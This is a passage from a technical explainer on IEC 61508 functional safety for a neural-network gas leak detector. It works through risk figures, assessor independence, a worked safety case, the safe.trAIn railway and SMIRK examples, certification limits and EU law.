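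The gas plant could have the same problem. Suppose the conventional detector misses 5% of leaks, and in four fifths of those cases the wind carries the gas away from it. Even a detector whose electronics never failed would then miss 4% of leaks. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls the risk that remains when every safety function works the *minimum achievable risk*. More detectors of the same kind might barely reduce it, whereas a camera could detect the gas. The designer should look for another conventional sensor, such as one that picks up the sound of escaping gas. If none works, a design without the network leaves people exposed to those leaks.

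The IET guide accepts that the benefits of AI may outweigh an occasional wrong decision if the AI detects serious threats that were previously undetectable. It expresses more doubt about high-consequence uses, and questions whether AI is trustworthy enough to replace conventional protection.

The owner could let the network close the valve as an extra measure, without counting it towards the safety target. Suppose the plant already meets its target of one fatal event in 10,000 years, and the network catches 80% of the leaks that the other protection misses. It would prevent 0.00008 fatal events a year. But if it also caused 12 spurious trips a year, and each restart had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, it would add 0.00012 fatal events a year and make the plant more dangerous. With only one spurious trip a year, it would add just 0.00001 and make the plant safer. Fowler accounts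 for this by subtracting the risk from incorrect operation when calculating how much a safety function reduces total risk.

The numerical method in IEC 61508 sets an upper limit on the remaining risk, but it has no term for deaths that a rejected network would have prevented. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle partly fills this gap because it can require further protection even after the plant meets its target. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* traces the phrase to an English court judgment of 1949. The standard's annexes on tolerable risk are only guidance, so any duty to apply ALARP has to come from elsewhere, such as British law.

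ALARP would not necessarily require the network either. With one spurious trip a year and one death per fatal event, the network would prevent a net 0.0014 deaths over 20 years. At £2 million per death prevented, that is worth £2,800, so the owner could probably refuse to spend £50,000 on it.

The benefit would be much larger at a plant that relied on the conventional detector alone, with a fatal event every 400 years. A network that halved this risk would prevent 0.025 deaths over 20 years, worth £50,000. Neither arrangement would be acceptable in a new plant under IEC 61508, because both miss the target. Rejecting both makes sense if the owner can choose not to run the plant, but less sense for road traffic, where people will keep driving themselves if regulators reject an automated car. GAMAB and the positive risk balance, by contrast, take the existing risk into account.

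If an existing plant turned out to have inadequate protection and the owner could not shut it down immediately, the network could serve as a temporary extra measure. The owner would still have to weigh the extra spurious trips, and could not claim that the network made the risk tolerable while work on the welded joints and the fence continued.

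## Writing the safety case and having it assessed

Suppose the gas plant's owner keeps the network and adds the conventional gas detector, so that either device can close the valve. The developer has calculations, test results, training records and an analysis of shared failures. Before gas enters the pipework, someone who did not build the system must decide whether this material shows that the risk is tolerable.

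### Documents, validation and assessment

IEC 61508 requires several kinds of check, and engineers often confuse them. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains the definitions in the standard's 2010 edition. The last column of this table applies those definitions to the gas plant.

| Check | Question | Gas plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did this phase of the work meet its requirements? | An engineer checks that the training data include every hazardous scenario |
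| Validation | Does the system meet its safety requirements? | The team releases gas and times the valve |
| Audit | Do people follow the planned procedures effectively? | An auditor checks that nobody used the verification pictures for training |
| Functional safety assessment | Does the evidence show that the system is safe enough? | An assessor judges whether the staged leaks resemble real ones |

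A system can pass validation and still be dangerous, because validation only checks the system against its requirements. In the gas plant, the valve could pass every validation test even if the requirements wrongly left out small releases. The assessor therefore also has to check whether the requirements are complete and sufficient.

The standard requires enough documentation for people to carry out, manage and assess each phase of the lifecycle. A draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) requires the validation record to include the version of the safety requirements, the test equipment with its calibration data, the exact configuration under test, and any differences between expected and actual results. For the gas plant, the configuration would have to include the weights, the alarm threshold and the camera settings. The team would also have to document how it analysed each unexpected result,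 including any missed leak it attributed to a bad test, and why it continued or went back.

Under the same draft, the assessors must have access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information. They can work in stages, but they must carry out an assessment before the hazards are present. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, suggests assessing safety in five stages. The first three follow the safety requirements, the design and the final validation. The fourth comes during operation and the fifth after modifications. The 61508 Association warns that owners often plan only the assessment just before start-up, when its findings come too late to prevent wasted work. In the gas plant, for example, if an assessor rejected the definition of a leak after the team had staged several hundred leaks, the team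 might have to stage them all again.

According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically need a few days to prepare an assessment and another day or two for the visit and interviews. They only spot-check the main documents. That may be enough for a function built from familiar parts, but it leaves little time to examine a network's training data. The assessors also need to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, because the most serious problems tend to be in areas nobody has addressed. For example, an assessor who knew nothing about neural networks would probably not ask who was standing beside the pipe in the training pictures.

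### How independent the assessor has to be

The required independence depends on the SIL. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* summarises the 2010 rules for the design of a safety system:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
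| 4 | Independent organisation | |

The 1997 draft gives reasons for choosing the stricter option, including a complex design, new technology and a lack of experience with similar designs. All of these apply to the gas plant's network, so at least an independent department should assess a SIL 2 function that contains it. For the other phases, such as hazard analysis and operation, the draft has a separate table that bases the assessor's level of independence on the possible consequences. If a leak could kill several people, the same reasons would favour an independent organisation for those phases.

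Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces IEC guidance that a company can use its own experts as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the developers. The third edition of IEC 61508 will extend the 2010 edition's requirements on independence. The IEC's 2025 draft adds a mandatory annex that sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment.

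### How a safety case organises the evidence

Adler and Klaes point out that an auditor can check every document a safety standard demands, but the argument that links these documents to safety stays implicit. That argument depends on assumptions made by the committee that wrote the standard, for instance that safety functions are fairly simple. Those assumptions may not hold for a neural network, so its developer needs to write the argument out.

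A safety case makes *claims*, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the valve closes in time". An *argument* explains why a claim follows from more detailed claims. *Evidence*, such as a test report, supports the most detailed claims. The *context* is the plant, version and conditions the case covers, and an *assumption* is a statement accepted without proof.

Many developers draw these statements as a tree. Zhao and colleagues list the Goal Structuring Notation as one of the two most popular notations. In this notation, claims are "goals", arguments are "strategies" and pieces of evidence are "solutions". An "away goal" repeats a claim that another part of the case supports.

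Suppliers can write parts of the case. The network's supplier might claim that the network detects leaks if the pictures are in focus, and the camera's supplier might claim that the camera keeps them in focus. The developer then has to check that each assumption in one part matches a claim in another. For some assumptions, no supplier can make a matching claim. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which may require restricting what the workers wear. In the gas plant, the owner would have to keep scaffolding out of the camera's view.

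Safety cases are new to some of the industries that use IEC 61508. Wolny and colleagues say that they are the exception in machinery manufacturing, and that neither IEC 61508 nor the technical report on AI considers them. However, a note in the 2025 draft of the third edition says that a developer can use a safety case to demonstrate conformity. Wolny and colleagues also cite a judgement that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. Setting out an argument as a tree of claims makes it easier to examine but no stronger, and Wolny and colleagues find no consensus on how to structure a safety case for AI.

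### A safety case for the gas plant

The following case covers one plant, one version of the weights, and leaks from the pipework in the camera's view. Its figures are illustrative. The top claim, which the other claims support, is that fatal leaks happen no more than once in 10,000 years.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaks happen at most 0.1 times a year | Records from this plant and similar ones | Two leaks within three years |
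| 2. An unstopped leak kills with a probability of at most 0.5 | A study of ignition sources and where people work | The owner opens a workshop beside the pipework |
| 3. The controller and valve fail on at most 0.0008 of demands | Component failure rates and a valve test every eight weeks | The valve sticks more often than predicted |
| 4. The network misses at most 0.01 of leaks | 299 staged leaks without a miss, in a realistic mix of weather | The network responds to the technician and not to the gas |
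| 5. The gas detector misses at most 0.05 of leaks | Its reliability data and a study of wind at the site | The wind carries gas past the detector more often than the study predicts |
| 6. Outside heavy steam, the two devices fail independently | An analysis of wiring, power, weather and maintenance | One faulty power supply disables both |
| 7. At most 0.01 of leaks happen in heavy steam, and both devices miss at most 0.05 of those | Records of steam, and 59 staged leaks in steam without a joint miss | Steam makes leaks more likely |
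| 8. Spurious trips cause at most 0.00001 deaths a year | A trial with the network disconnected from the valve, and a study of the restart procedure | Trips are frequent, or restarting is dangerous |

Claims 4, 5 and 6 give the probability that both devices miss a leak outside heavy steam:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

Claim 7 gives the same figure for leaks in steam. Adding the controller and valve, the whole pathway fails on this fraction of demands:

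0.0005 + 0.0005 + 0.0008 = 0.0018

(The camera's hardware adds only about 0.00001, because the gas detector backs it up.) Fatal leaks then occur at this frequency:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.0018 = 0.00009 per year

That is below 0.0001, the limit the owner set as tolerable for fatal leaks. But a cautious assessor would want the remaining 0.00001 to cover deaths during restarts, as it does in claim 8.

Adding the gas detector cuts the network's test campaign from 2,995 staged leaks to 299, plus the 59 in steam. Using two campaigns does not reduce the 95% confidence, provided the other figures are right. If the pathway is worse than 0.0018, at least one of the two tested figures must be too optimistic, and the campaign for that figure had at most a 5% chance of passing.

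Besides presenting the calculation, the developer has to claim in the safety case that the hardware and supporting code conform to IEC 61508, that the evidence about the network replaces the Part 3 methods that do not work for trained weights, and that no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable.

### Where the gas plant's case is weakest

Claim 7 is the easiest to get wrong. The steam records show how often steam is present, but the calculation needs the frequency of steam *during leaks*. If a leaking steam pipe drips onto the flanges and corrodes them, gas leaks will be more common near steam. Suppose 10% of leaks happen in steam instead of 1%. The joint misses in steam would rise from 0.0005 to 0.005, and the whole pathway would fail on 0.0063 of demands, about three times the limit. The 59 tests would still be valid, because they only measure what happens once steam is present.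 An assessor should therefore ask for a map of the steam pipes as well as the test report.

Both devices could also miss a leak for a shared reason other than steam that the engineers haven't thought of. They could avoid relying on a list of causes by testing the devices together in realistic conditions, but to support the figure of 0.0005 they would need 5,990 staged leaks with none missed by both devices. Adding a third sensor that works differently, such as one that detects the sound of escaping gas, might cost less than running that many tests.

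Claim 4 depends on how closely the staged leaks resemble real ones. The developer can check this cheaply before the main campaign by releasing gas remotely with nobody in view. If the network misses several of these leaks, the tests with a technician present would be worthless.

Claim 8 has the least evidence. If each restart has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, the plant can tolerate one spurious trip a year. A year-long trial without a false alarm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three a year. The owner would need three years without a false alarm to support a rate of one a year. It would probably be easier to make restarting three times safer, for instance by letting staff reopen the valve from outside the hazardous area. An assessor could reasonably give the case qualified acceptance, on condition that the owner changes the restart procedure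 before start-up.

### The safe.trAIn railway argument

The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles on the track. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), both at Siemens, describe in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* how the argument links a list of typical AI problems to a controlled development process.

The list contains 22 *AI safety concerns*, underlying problems specific to AI that may make a system less safe. The team breaks each concern down into goals for this particular train. For example, robustness to fog and heavy rain matters for the train but would not matter for a vehicle inside a factory. The team then turns each goal into a checkable requirement, with a numerical threshold if possible, and assigns a measurement or countermeasure to a phase of development. The results become evidence in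 the safety case. The process combines the lifecycle in the railway standard EN 50126-1 with the AMLAS method.

The top claim is that the obstacle detector is safe because the developers have dealt with every concern sufficiently. The project identified ways to do this for 17 of the 22:

| Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels, biased or unrepresentative data, and poor division of the data | Measurements of data quality |
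| Overfitting, poor robustness and poor explainability | Training curves, robustness tests and explanation methods |
| Poor planning, documentation, data sources, understanding of the data, and model design | Reviews and documents |
| An inadequate description of the operating conditions | A documented process for defining and maintaining the description |
| Too little information for the people who use the system | Records of the whole lifecycle and a user manual |
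| Faults in integration, hardware problems and unsuitable operating data | Ordinary software practices, tests on the final hardware, and trials on a track or alongside normal operation |

Four concerns remained unresolved. The team could not show that synthetic pictures were close enough to real ones. It lacked sufficient methods for finding rare and difficult cases and for reliably recognising situations outside the training data. The project did not address uncertainty in the network's results. Methods existed for detecting *data drift*, a change in the inputs during operation, but nobody had applied them to this train.

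The remaining concern was *concept drift*, a change in what the network is supposed to recognise. Zeller and Schnitzer consider it irrelevant because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. That is fair for people, but other obstacles could change. Electric scooters, for instance, became common within a few years.

These gaps are serious because a detector that works well in ordinary conditions is most likely to miss an obstacle in a rare situation or after conditions change. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) explains the method in more detail and works through three concerns that are especially critical for the train: wrong labels, synthetic data and poor robustness. The project could construct a theoretical argument about synthetic data but could not demonstrate it.

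Even if the team closed every gap, meeting all the thresholds would not establish how many obstacles the train will fail to detect. Experts have to choose many of the thresholds because they may not be able to determine how much a particular concern affects the train's safety. Zeller and Schnitzer also do not regard such lists as complete, and advise developers to add concerns specific to their own system. For the gas plant, the list would be a useful check on the evidence for claim 4, but it could not replace the 299 staged leaks.

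The project team wrote an example safety case, limited to certain functions and aspects of AI, and had it assessed. Zeller and Schnitzer do not name the assessor or report a verdict, so the example is not evidence that a railway authority would accept the argument. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), an earlier paper from the project, describes the safety of driverless trains in complex scenarios on open track as generally unsolved.

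### The SMIRK pedestrian braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The case follows AMLAS and does not cover a whole car. Zeller and Schnitzer note that the safety argument is huge even though SMIRK has very restricted operating conditions, and they find it unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

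Their comment suggests a practical problem for assessors. The gas plant's eight claims fit in one table, but each refers to reports that may run to hundreds of pages, and a team on site for two days can check only a small part of them. The developer can help by marking the claims that would change the conclusion if they were wrong, as in the last column of the table.

### What a SIL certificate covers

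The IEC does not certify that products conform to its standards. Independent companies do this, and each certificate has limits. Lundteigen describes an ABB controller that TÜV SÜD has certified for safety functions. Its safety manual restricts how engineers may program it. For example, they may use one graphical language only up to SIL 2. The certificate helps a plant's developer argue that the controller is suitable, but it does not cover the plant's hazard analysis or the developer's program. Similarly, under the IEC's 2025 draft, developers may apply Part 1 to part of a safety function, but this does not give that part a final SIL.

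A certificate for a product that contains a neural network could therefore cover the electronics, the code that runs the network, the supplier's development process or the trained weights. Only a certificate for the weights would directly support claim 4, and only for the version and conditions the certifier examined. Because the 2010 edition has no method for checking trained weights, a buyer should ask for the test report behind the certificate and check which leaks, weather and failure rate it covers.

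Some products use AI near a hazard without relying on it for safety. Wolny and colleagues give examples such as monitoring the danger zone around a circular saw, and report that manufacturers have already introduced some of these applications as assistance functions. A certificate for a machine with such a function may be valid without showing how often the AI fails to detect a hand.

Some certificates for conventional devices rely on experience in service. Lundteigen cites Exida, another certification company, as suggesting 30 million operating hours in at least ten different applications. A change to the hardware or software can invalidate that experience. This is a particular problem for a network whose supplier issues new weights every few months, because each version may be replaced before it has built up enough hours.

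### When EU law requires outside assessment

IEC 61508 may allow a company to use its own assessors where the law does not. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under the regulation, a *notified body* (an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) must examine certain safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Wolny and colleagues interpret this requirement as covering systems that continue to learn in use, but not networks with fixed weights.

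A fixed network may still need outside assessment. The regulation's second list of products includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. For these, a notified body may have to be involved if no *harmonised standard* covers the product. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply.

The EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component of a product and the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

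Together, the two laws can impose different duties on the same device depending on whether a harmonised standard covers it. Suppose a saw has a fixed network that detects hands and stops the blade. If no harmonised standard covers the device, a notified body may have to assess it, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. Once a suitable standard exists, the device could move to a category with less strict duties, although the danger to the operator's hands would be unchanged. Wolny and colleagues also point out that neither law includes a reason why meeting its requirements should be enough to make a product safe. A manufacturer therefore still needs a safety case, and even one that follows the available guidance may not convince a notified body.

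The machinery rules may not apply to a leak detector in a fixed gas plant, so the plant's owner would have to check which product and workplace laws do apply.

### What reopens the case after installation

An assessor's acceptance applies to the plant as it was when assessed. The 1997 draft of Part 1 requires the owner to record when and why each demand occurred, how the protection performed, and what faults the technicians found during maintenance. The owner then compares these records with the predictions in the risk analysis. A new analysis and a request for a modification can follow from more frequent demands or failures, a systematic fault, a new law, or a change in how people use the equipment.

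Suppose the first real leak after installation is one that the network misses and the gas detector catches. Nobody is hurt, but the evidence for claim 4 is now one miss in 300 leaks. If the real leak counts the same as a staged one, the 95% upper limit on the network's miss rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.0157. The whole pathway becomes:

0.0157 × 0.05 + 0.0005 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.0021

This slightly exceeds the limit of 0.002, so one missed leak is enough to reopen the safety case, even though the protection worked. As with a miss during testing, the investigators should look for the cause before they run more tests.

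The plant will have few chances to learn in this way, since it expects one leak in ten years. The owner could stage 30 leaks a year to look for drift caused by, for example, a clouded lens or a new building that reflects sunlight. If the miss rate had risen to 10%, the network would have a 96% chance of missing at least one of the 30. At a miss rate of 2%, which is enough to put the pathway over its limit, the chance would be only 45%. Regular tests can therefore reveal a large deterioration but may not reveal a small one for several years. The owner should also monitor the brightness and sharpness of the pictures, and have someone review the safety case before any change to the area in view.

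Retraining counts as a modification, even if the supplier calls it an improvement. The 1997 draft requires a formal request that gives the reasons for the change and the hazards it may affect. An *impact analysis* then determines which lifecycle phases the engineers must repeat. They must not assume that the original tests are still suitable. For the gas plant's network, new weights would normally mean repeating the 299 staged leaks and the 59 in steam.

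The impact analysis also has to cover safety during the change. If the owner switched the network off for two months of testing, the gas detector would work alone and the pathway would fail on about 5.1% of demands. Those two months would carry about as much risk as the plant is allowed in four years. A better plan is to leave the old version in control while the new one processes the same pictures without being able to close the valve. If the old version has a dangerous flaw, the owner needs temporary protection or has to stop the gas.

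Software can shorten this work. In the safe.trAIn process, an automated pipeline produces much of the evidence for the safety case, so the developers can regenerate that evidence for a new version. Experts must still judge some of the results, and the process requires a successful independent assessment before the train goes into operation.

Lundteigen writes that owners have to recalculate the PFD at regular intervals from the failures they have experienced, even if nothing seems to change. They also need a new functional safety assessment from time to time, for example every five years. In five years, the gas plant would probably have had no real leaks, so the assessor would have to rely on about 150 staged leaks, 32 valve tests and the log of spurious trips.
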